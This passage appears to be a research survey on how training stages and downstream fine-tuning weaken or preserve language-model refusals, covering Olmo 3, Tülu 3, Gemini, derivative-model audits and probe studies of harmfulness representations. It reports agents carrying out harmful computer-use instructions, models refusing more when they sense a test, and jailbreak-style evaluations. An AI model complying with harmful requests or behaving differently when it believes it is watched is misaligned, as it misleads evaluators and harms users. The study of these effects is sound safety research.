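Some newer agents also act on harmful instructions that general models mostly decline. In *SEAM* (2026), agents operate a computer through its screen, and the user's instruction sometimes states why the task is harmful. When it did, general-purpose models carried out the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of tasks, while two open models built for computer use did so in 71.6% and 50.7%. Specialized training may have weakened their refusals, but they may also have started with less safety training, and comparing different finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

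## Which stages lose safety in published pipelines?

In published pipelines, models learn most of their refusals during SFT and often lose some during DPO. Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken refusals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI releases after each stage, which let researchers follow one model through a full-scale training run. But the institute designed the stages to produce a good model, and most of them mix safety data with other data, so part of a stage's data can teach refusals while the rest weakens them.

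### Olmo 3 from base to release

Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Seven are the base model and three training stages from each of two branches: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes a reasoning trace first. Each version gave one answer to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The table gives the share of final answers that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled unsafe.

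| Copy | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate by 2.3 to 4.4 points in both branches and on both lists. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in three of the four cases.

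Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT copy twice with the same settings and got 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely word. The final Instruct model's 3.9% is therefore no evidence of a loss. On AILuminate, the same two runs gave 4.8% and 5.4%, so the rise to 9.8% is real. That is about 60 more unsafe answers, about 50 of which had already appeared after DPO.

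Compliance also rose during DPO when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts many more answers as compliance. By its labels, the Instruct model complied with 14.2% of requests after SFT, 24.9% after DPO and 24.1% after reinforcement learning. The Think model's rates at the same stages were 34.9%, 46.3% and 34.6%.

The two branches are less separate than they look in the table. Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint because this improved its benchmark scores. The Instruct model therefore had two rounds of SFT. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% after the first and to 3.0% after the second, before DPO raised it. The second round had about 2.15 million prompts, of which only 5%, or roughly 100,000, were safety prompts. Evidently, the ordinary instruction data didn't weaken refusals when it was mixed with that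 many examples of refusing.

### The developers' own scores

Ettinger et al. and Lambert et al. also report a safety score after each stage, averaged over six tests, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
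| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

In these scores, Olmo 3 7B Instruct loses safety during the reinforcement learning stage, but in the tests by Latif and colleagues, most of the loss occurs during DPO. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests the average includes. The next table breaks down the average. Several of the tests use jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals.

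| Test | What raises the score | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | safe answers to harmful requests | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| WildGuard | safe answers to adversarial prompts | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| DoAnythingNow | refusing one well-known type of jailbreak | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| TrustLLM | refusing 13 types of jailbreak | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | refusing disguised harmful requests | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
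| WildJailbreak, harmless | answering similar harmless requests | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| XSTest | refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |

The average counts the two halves of WildJailbreak as one test. During DPO, the model's score on the harmful half fell by 8.4 points and its score on the harmless half rose by 8.3, so the combined score barely moved. Without the harmless half and XSTest, the remaining five scores average 88.4 after SFT, 86.9 after DPO and 83.6 after reinforcement learning. By this measure, DPO weakened the model's refusals somewhat, and reinforcement learning weakened them more.

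The kind of request explains more of the gap. During reinforcement learning, the three jailbreak scores fell by 3 to 8 points, while the score on HarmBench, which contains mostly plain requests, hardly changed. Latif and colleagues also used mostly plain requests, so their tests could easily have missed this loss. The DPO results are harder to reconcile, because the model became safer on HarmBench but less safe on both of Latif and colleagues' lists. HarmBench includes requests such as reproducing copyrighted text and uses a different classifier to judge the answers, but neither difference obviously explains the opposite results.

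DPO had the same effects on the larger Instruct model, but they were bigger. The model's refusals of harmful WildJailbreak requests fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. Its overall score fell by only 3.2 points. Reinforcement learning then raised its refusals of harmful requests to 60.5%, whereas the smaller model's kept falling. The smaller model's loss at that stage is therefore not a general effect of this kind of reinforcement learning.

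The developers' safety scores for the Think models improved at every stage. This result matches Latif and colleagues' finding on reinforcement learning but contradicts their finding on DPO. Both teams removed the reasoning traces before judging, so harmful text in the traces can't explain the disagreement. The smaller Think model had plenty of room to improve after SFT, when it refused only 23.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests.

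In Tülu 3, the 405-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 safety points during DPO and regained 1.2 during RLVR. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO and RLVR, a loss of 7.6 points. Preference pairs that reward compliance are a likely cause of many of these DPO losses, as in the 70-billion-parameter version.

### How pure is the reinforcement learning stage?

Tülu 3's RLVR stage, which has no safety prompts, is the closest thing in these pipelines to a helpfulness-only stage. The 405-billion-parameter model's average score on six safety tests rose by 1.2 points in this stage, which suggests that such a stage can leave refusals intact. However, this is a small change in a single model.

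The equivalent stage of Olmo 3 is less purely helpfulness training, even though it has no safety category. The Instruct model's general chat prompts include 18,955 from the Tülu 3 SFT data, and 12% of the full Tülu 3 SFT data is safety prompts. If Ettinger and colleagues drew a representative sample, the stage included about 2,200 safety prompts, or 1.3% of its total. Their filtering could have raised or lowered that number.

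In this stage, a second language model, Qwen3 32B, judges chat answers because a program can't check them. The judge's instructions list qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and an appropriate level of detail, but don't mention harm. For prompts from Tülu 3, the judge is also given a reference answer. If that reference is a refusal, a model that refuses will probably score well. Other chat prompts have no reference, so a harmful but thorough answer could score higher than a refusal, unless the judge's own safety training leads it to mark harmful answers down.

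### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The other five copies that Latif and colleagues tested skipped SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base model to study how a base model's data affects later training. They call this set-up RL-Zero. They trained four of the copies on one type of task each, and the fifth on all four types.

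| Trained on | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing further (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| All four | 20.2% | 25.8% |

These models had no safety training to lose, so the table can't measure lost refusals. It does show how much the reward matters. With the same algorithm and starting model, the final unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%. Training on mathematics had little effect. The unsafe rate fell on one list and rose on the other, and both changes could be due to chance.

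General chat had the worst result, with compliance with harmful requests rising from 55.4% to 89.0% as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge. This makes sense for a reward based on how good an answer looks to a judge. A base model often fails to answer a question at all, and training it to give full, relevant answers also makes it better at answering harmful questions.

The low rate after instruction-following training is more puzzling, but the model probably didn't learn to refuse. The judge also counts empty or useless answers as safe. The instruction-following reward is based only on a program's check of constraints such as a required length, so a model can earn it without saying anything useful. In a separate run that started from the Think SFT copy, Ettinger and colleagues found that training on instruction following alone made the model worse at ordinary chat, which they avoided by mixing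 in other tasks. Measuring how often the RL-Zero model answers harmless questions would help show whether it is refusing harmful requests or just failing to give useful answers.

### Models that notice the test

Continuing reinforcement learning produced the largest change in any of these safety scores. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued on the same data to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The model refused 71.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, up from 25.6%, and its HarmBench score rose from 73.5 to 89.7. It also became more cautious with harmless WildJailbreak requests, answering 92.3% of them, down from 99.7%.

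The model scored much better on safety after more training on mathematics, code, instructions and chat. Later training could raise this score without changing how the model treats real users, if it makes the model better at recognizing test questions and the model refuses more often when it recognizes one.

Researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to search open models' reasoning traces for remarks that the request might be a test. They found such remarks in roughly 3–6% of responses, and in those responses the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the others. Olmo 3.1 made these remarks nearly twice as often as Olmo 3.

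Test awareness seems to have too small an effect to explain the rise in the safety score. Suppose the share of responses in which the model remarks that it may be in a test doubled from 3% to 6%, and each remark made a refusal 18 points more likely. The overall refusal rate would rise by $0.03 \times 18 \approx 0.5$ points, while the safety score rose by 14.8. The true effect of a remark may be smaller than 18 points, because a crude request for bomb instructions is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused anyway. But the calculation leaves out any tests a model recognizes without saying so in its trace, so test awareness still makes the improvement less certain.

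Test awareness can also distort a comparison between stages. In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, remarks about being tested are common after SFT, much rarer after DPO, and more common again as reinforcement learning goes on. They are common after SFT partly because the SFT answers to safety prompts came from DeepSeek-R1, which often makes such remarks. Measured safety would also tend to fall after DPO and then recover, as Latif and colleagues found in the smaller Think model. Part of the apparent damage from DPO could therefore reflect the model recognizing tests less often. The Instruct models can't be checked this way because they write no traces.

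### Gemini after SFT and at release

A comparison of Gemini models gave different results for the later stages. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining, gave them only the usual Gemini SFT, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of model had similar scores on the safety tests, which measured both unsafe answers to harmful prompts and over-refusal of harmless ones. They also recognized evaluations at similar rates, so later training doesn't raise test awareness in every pipeline. The team had expected larger differences. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior, but warned that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

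The result is encouraging because it suggests that a long reinforcement learning stage doesn't have to weaken refusals. But it compares only two points, with several kinds of training between them, so it measures the net effect of everything after SFT rather than the effect of helpfulness training alone. If one stage made Gemini more willing to help with harmful requests and another taught it to refuse them again, the production model could end up close to the SFT-only model. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the data or rewards in those stages, but a company preparing a public release has good reason to include safety among them.

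### Can these pipelines rank the stages?

DPO has the worst safety record. It raised the unsafe rate in all four comparisons by Latif and colleagues and lowered the developers' safety score in two of five models. Reinforcement learning raised the unsafe rate in one of four comparisons and lowered the safety score in one of five models. SFT has the best record, but largely because its training data includes safety data. Lambert and colleagues got a much less safe model when they left that data out.

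This ranking covers particular recipes and could change with different data. About 10% of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from safety prompts, twice the share in its SFT data, but refusals of many harmful requests still fell. The number of safety prompts in a stage is evidently a poor predictor of how that stage affects refusals.

Reinforcement learning always started from a model that had just been through DPO, so some of its apparent benefit could be recovery from damage that DPO had done. Ettinger and colleagues also selected which model to release from each stage. They tried several learning rates and amounts of preference data, then chose among the results by benchmark scores and informal conversations with the models. Another version with equally good benchmark scores might have had a different refusal rate.

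Two of their side experiments could have helped separate these effects. In one, they skipped DPO and ran reinforcement learning directly after SFT, and in the other they removed the safety prompts from a trial set of preference pairs. They compared the resulting models on mathematics, coding, knowledge and other general skills, but published no safety scores for either experiment.

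## How do models derived from open-weight releases fare?

Some public models built on released chat models refuse far less than the originals, several have barely changed, and at least one became much more cautious. The clearest drops in refusals so far are in s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, which were trained on long reasoning traces. For most other derivatives, nobody has published a comparison with the original model.

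Many models are derived from open-weight releases. In January 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, listed 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 617 adapters for it (small sets of added weights, as in LoRA), according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted 49,982 adapters with valid configuration files among about 835,000 models on the site.

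### Small derivatives of Llama and Qwen

Han and Takahashi carried out the broadest audit of models derived from open-weight releases. They compared the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight of its relatives, and the chat model Qwen3-1.7B with four. Their safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, averaged over five lists, including HarmBench and AdvBench. A 5-point fall means that average harmful compliance rose by 5 points. The table shows the change in this score, in points, for the eight derivatives trained for a task or for general conversation.

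| Derivative | Trained for | Safety | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APIGen-FC (Llama) | calling software tools | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama) | calling software tools | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| CyberXP Agent (Llama) | assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
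| code-instruct (Llama) | programming | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | conversation | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | calling tools, by RLVR | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group. This overstates the effect of further training because one of the eight "derivatives" is Meta's base model, which never had the chat model's safety training and scores 17.5 points lower.

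Two other models, code-instruct and Aegis-SFT-DPO, probably came from that base model as well. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one layer differ from the chat model's. The distance is 18.3% for the base model and for both of these models, but no more than 3.8% for any other Llama derivative. If both started from the base model, they had no chat-model refusals to lose. The maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO did use a content-safety dataset, but it was evidently less effective than Meta's own safety training. The first four models in the table lost an average of only 0.6 points.

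Sushi-Coder is the best example of a real loss of safety on harmful requests. But it also answered fewer harmless requests and did much worse on knowledge and reasoning, so its training seems to have damaged the model broadly. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, the other model that changed a lot, handled more harmful requests safely but answered far fewer harmless ones, so it had become more reluctant in general.

These losses are mostly much smaller than those in the controlled experiments by Cao and colleagues, where LoRA training on ordinary instructions typically raised compliance by about 20 points. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because tool calls have a fixed format, and training on data with short, fixed answers also did little damage in those experiments.

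The test conditions may explain more of this result. Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which could hide a loss that would appear without it. One model in the sample had its refusals deliberately removed and was advertised as having none, yet its safety score fell by only 1.9 points, so the test may well miss real damage.

The judging is another weakness. Three language models labeled each answer, and the majority label was final. In a check on about 276,000 answers from versions of the models that Han and Takahashi had patched to be safer, all three judges gave the same label only 22.4% of the time. Changes of a few points in this audit therefore mean little.

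### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B is a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo. Latif and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they describe as its starting point. The table gives the share of responses judged unsafe.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | VibeThinker-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate, one answer per request | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| SORRY-Bench, one answer per request | 12.3% | 14.5% |
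| SORRY-Bench, scored by its own judge | 28.2% | 38.5% |
| 200 requests, eight tries each, final answers | 12.3% | 16.6% |
| 200 requests, eight tries each, whole responses | 10.5% | 15.4% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. They also depend on how VibeThinker's many missing answers are counted. If those count as safe, its rate on each list falls to about 12%, below the Qwen model's.

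The test with eight tries is better evidence because VibeThinker gave at least one final answer to every request. In that test, its rate was 4 to 5 points higher than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's. But Qwen's rates in the last two rows differ by 1.8 points, even though both rows are based on the same text because Qwen writes no reasoning trace. Latif and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison between the two models.

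The result reversed when Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. On average across the 20 styles, the Qwen model complied with 38.0% of requests and VibeThinker with 29.0%. In the style that drew the most compliance from each model, the rates were 94.3% and 58.8%. VibeThinker may have failed to understand or finish some of these requests, so its lower rates don't prove that it refuses more reliably.

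VibeThinker probably lost some refusals on plain requests, but far fewer than s1.1-32B did. Latif and colleagues considered VibeThinker unsafe enough to use as the test case for a repair method.

### A security model from Cisco

Cisco's cybersecurity model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, is one of the few specialist models whose makers published a refusal test. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested each model on 400 HarmBench requests and counted how many it refused or otherwise handled safely.

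| Model and set-up | Handled safely |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, with its system prompt | 95.00% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, no system prompt | 54.25% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with a system prompt | 93.00% |
| The same, with Llama Guard 3 as a filter | 98.25% |

Without a system prompt, the reasoning model handled 34 fewer requests safely than Meta's chat model, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. But the reasoning model never had the chat model's refusals, because Cisco built it from the Llama 3.1 base model. Cisco continued the base model's pretraining on 8 billion tokens of security text, then used SFT on about two million examples, some of them about safety, followed by RLVR. The comparison is therefore between two models with different safety training.

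Yang and colleagues compared the model before and after RLVR on 19 tests of security knowledge and general skills, but none of these measured refusals. Running HarmBench at both points would have shown whether RLVR weakened refusals, and it would have taken little extra work because they already had the benchmark running.

The system prompt raised the share of safe responses by 39 points without changing any weights. This helps a company that controls its own deployment, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out. The increase also shows how much the prompt in Han and Takahashi's audit could have masked weakened refusals.

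Nor is 62.75% a general measure of Meta's chat model, which refused almost everything in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

### Law, medicine and finance

In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested nine specialist models for law, medicine and finance, along with ten general or safety models. They wrote 2,635 harmful requests based on professional codes of ethics, and three experts in the field had to agree on each one. Two language models then scored the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with no system prompt.

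Several specialist models had the worst scores, especially in law and finance. When asked how to leak a client's secrets to the press without getting caught, DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps, while GPT-4o refused. Hui and colleagues observed that legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's question and offered a workaround. AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca did better, so specialist training doesn't always lead to a poor score.

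This is good evidence that some professional models give unethical help, but weak evidence that specialist training removed their refusals. Hui and colleagues did not compare each model with its parent. Some of the models also had further pretraining on specialist text and may have started from base models that rarely refused.

The requests are also unusual. In one, the user asks how to show only the profitable years in a performance report. Financial advisers must not do this, but a general chat model may never have learned to refuse such a request. For medicine, *SafeTune* is still more informative because it compares the same Llama model before and after training on consultations.

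### What the developer of a derivative lacks

Someone who adapts an open-weight model usually has little more than its weights, because most open models come without their training code or data (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

The missing safety data matters most, because a developer who had it could mix some of the original refusals into the new training set. This seems to have worked in the second round of SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct. Public safety datasets such as the one in Tülu 3 are a substitute, but they may not cover the requests that a particular parent model learned to refuse.

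Without the rest of the original training mix, the developer also can't tell how the model learned to refuse. It may have learned from human examples or copied the refusals of another company's model. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard form. Not knowing them makes it harder to predict what new training will disturb, for instance through examples that closely resemble the old safety data.

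The third gap, a safety test before release, is the easiest to close. HarmBench needs only a few hundred answers and a judge. The available counts suggest that few developers publish such a test:

- Han and Takahashi searched the pages of 2,688 derivatives of four small models, with a language model as reader. Only 147 (5.5%) documented any safety aim or measure. For derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, the count was 324 of 3,353 (9.7%).
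- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found a completed safety-risk field for 9,555 of about 98,000 models (9.8%).
- *RiskRAG* (2025) found that about 64,000 of 450,000 model pages had a section on risks in July 2024, but only 2,672 of those sections were unique.

None of these figures counts actual test results, which must be rarer still. Stating an aim doesn't measure whether the model meets it, and a risk section copied from the parent model's page can't describe what the new training did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found pages for 67% of the models on the site, so many have none.

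Other counts are much higher. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields on 75.2% of the pages for the 500 most-downloaded models, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some mention of safety evaluation on about 65% of 100 sampled pages. But many of the most popular models are original releases from companies such as Meta and Google, which have more detailed pages than a hobbyist's adapter does. Both studies also found little detail about safety. A typical page includes a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no named test or description of when the model fails.

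### Which models do auditors choose?

No audit has sampled derivatives at random. Han and Takahashi chose mainly among models with well-documented pages, which could make their sample safer than usual, since developers who write careful pages may also train more carefully. They also deliberately included some models that their makers had trained to be unsafe, which makes the sample less safe. Their averages therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary derivative loses refusals.

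Researchers are more likely to safety-test models that draw attention for their skills. VibeThinker-3B drew interest because it rivaled much larger models on reasoning tests, and s1.1-32B because it learned to reason from very few examples. Both are reasoning models, and a model fine-tuned for customer service may behave quite differently.

A derived model can also inherit a high unsafe rate from its parent. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an official Meta chat model, gave unsafe answers to 21.8% of AILuminate requests and 19.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, both higher than VibeThinker-3B's rates. A model derived from it could give unsafe answers to about one request in five even if further training had removed none of the parent's refusals.

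The comparison for the smaller VibeThinker-1.5B may instead overstate how much safety was lost in later training. The model gave unsafe answers to 54.5% of the AILuminate requests, compared with 10.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Latif and colleagues don't establish that this chat model was its parent. A model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same rate, 55.2%, and DeepSeek had built it from a base model with no safety training.

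## Does the model still recognize a harmful request?

The model usually still recognizes a harmful request, as far as researchers can measure. After harmless fine-tuning, a chat model's internal states still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model now answers most of the harmful ones. But a signal that appears just before the answer begins does fade, and within each model tested it fades most in the versions that lost their refusals.

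A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Both changes can produce the same harmful compliance rate, but they call for different repairs. Qi and colleagues named forgetting as a possible cause in 2023 but didn't test it. Cao and colleagues tested it using the same 138 fine-tuned models they used to compare datasets.

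### Harmfulness and refusal in aligned models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model's activations for a token form its hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers can treat each hidden state as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions along which two kinds of request differ. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

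In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Researchers had often assumed that this refusal direction also represents harmfulness. The team compared hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text around a user's message that marks where the answer begins. The model has read the whole request by either point, but at the second it is about to write its first word.

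When the model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request was close to those for other harmful requests, but its state at the end of the template was closer to those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect what the user wants, while the state at the end of the template reflects whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

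In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Moving the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test clearly shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because that direction makes refusal words such as "No" more likely.

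### The frozen probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's hidden states. Cao and colleagues trained probes on each aligned model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Each layer had two probes, one for the end of the request and one for the end of the template. The training set had 864 requests and the test set had another 576, and each set was half harmful. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions of each model.

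Freezing the probe matters because, if fine-tuning had changed the pattern of numbers that encodes harmfulness, a newly trained probe could learn the new pattern and score just as well. A frozen probe works only if the fine-tuned model still encodes harmfulness the way the aligned model did.

The probe gives each request a score, and the analysis compares the scores of the two classes:

$$f(h) = w\cdot z(h) + b, \qquad d' = \frac{\bar f_{\text{harmful}} - \bar f_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

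Here $h$ is a hidden state, $z(h)$ is the same state with each number rescaled to a common range, and $w$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learned. The separation $d'$ is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by $s$, the typical spread of scores within a class. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the classes as well as it did in the aligned model. For each fine-tuned model, Cao and colleagues report the median over the deeper layers.

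They also report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC can stay high while the separation shrinks. Suppose harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones −4, with a spread of 1, and the probe calls anything above 0 harmful. If the harmful average falls to 0 and nothing else changes, retention is 0.5 and the probe misses half of the harmful requests. But the AUROC is still 0.998, and a new threshold at −2 would classify about 98% of requests correctly.

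### Two tokens, two results

In the table, "refusals weakened" covers the 84 models whose harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, and "refusals kept" covers the other 54.

| Measure | End of the request | End of the template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median retention, refusals weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention, refusals kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
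| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusals weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well in the fine-tuned models as in the aligned ones. Even the Ministral-8B version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests had a retention of 1.03. In models with weakened refusals, the hidden states there typically shifted by about half the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, but this didn't reduce the separation that the probe measures.

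At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were. Where refusals had weakened, the gap between the two average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. These two changes imply a retention of about $0.53/1.30 = 0.41$, close to the reported median.

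The harmful requests that moved furthest toward the harmless end tended to be the ones the model then answered. On a scale where the aligned model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the median position at the end of the template was 0.39 for harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered and 0.62 for those they refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The aligned model's own scores were poor at predicting which requests its fine-tuned versions would answer, so the answered requests weren't simply borderline cases from the start.

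Three requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how this looks in practice. The numbers are positions on the same scale before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Request | End of the request | End of the template | Answer after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | complies |
| Grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | declines with a warning |
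| Steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | refuses |

The value at the end of the template doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. For the request about robbing a bank, the value fell only to 0.52, and the model answered. For the request about bacteria, it fell to 0.30, and the model still declined.

Retention at the end of the template also can't replace a compliance rate, because retention levels differ between models. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points retained 0.57 to 0.76, while five versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance had risen by no more than 8 points. Within each of the eight models, however, every version with weakened refusals retained less than every version that had kept them, although the margin in OLMo-2-13B was narrow (0.45 against 0.46).

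### A general change at the end of the template

Any fine-tuning will probably cause some change at the end of the template, because the model computes the first word of its answer there and is trained on the first word of every answer in the dataset. The fall in retention could therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning that has little to do with harm.

To check this, Cao and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its class. Length was unrelated to harmfulness in this test, so the probe shows how fine-tuning affects an irrelevant property. The probe's retention was 0.99 at the end of the request. At the end of the template, it fell to 0.72 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.58 in models that had lost some.

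General disturbance probably explains part of the drop to 0.38. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because the harmfulness probe retained more than the length probe in models that kept their refusals (0.87 against 0.72) and much less in the others. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusals also scored lower on the harmfulness probe than every version whose refusals weren't weakened. This was true of the length probe in only two models.

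Another part of the drop occurs because fine-tuning changes how the model encodes the information. When Cao and colleagues trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, retention at the end of the template was 0.67 where refusals had weakened. The new probes therefore recovered some, but not all, of the separation that the frozen probe missed.

The loss was also largest in the MLP modules. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP module, which processes each token separately. In models with weakened refusals, probes on the MLP outputs at the end of the template retained 0.37, compared with 0.48 for the attention outputs. This fits *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which traces harmfulness recognition mainly to attention and the production of refusals mainly to MLP modules. It also reports that post-training strengthens the production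 of refusals without consistently making harmfulness easier to read. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that benign fine-tuning disrupts the output side of the model.

### The first 25 updates

The signal at the end of the template fades very early in training. Cao and colleagues saved copies of the model during 40 of their LoRA runs, 22 of which ended with weakened refusals. In those 22, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 updates, or 200 training examples, and it ended at 0.45 after 200 updates. Compliance rose more slowly. In 15 of the 22 runs, it had made less than half of its total rise after 25 updates. In the runs where refusals did not weaken, retention stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 from the first saved copy to the last.

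*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measurement. It recomputed the refusal direction at several points during ordinary instruction tuning and compared it with the original. The direction drifted in all three models tested, most in the early stages.

The timing is weak evidence that the signal causes the behavior, although a signal that changes first is a plausible cause. Compliance measures only how many requests have switched from safe to harmful answers. A hidden state can change a lot before the answer switches, so compliance would lag behind the probe even if a deeper change caused both.

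The early drop could still be useful as a warning. In seven of the eight models, every run that ended with weakened refusals already had lower retention after 25 updates than every run that did not. A provider could measure retention without generating or judging any answers, but it would need other runs of the same model for comparison.

### Does the probe detect harm or wording?

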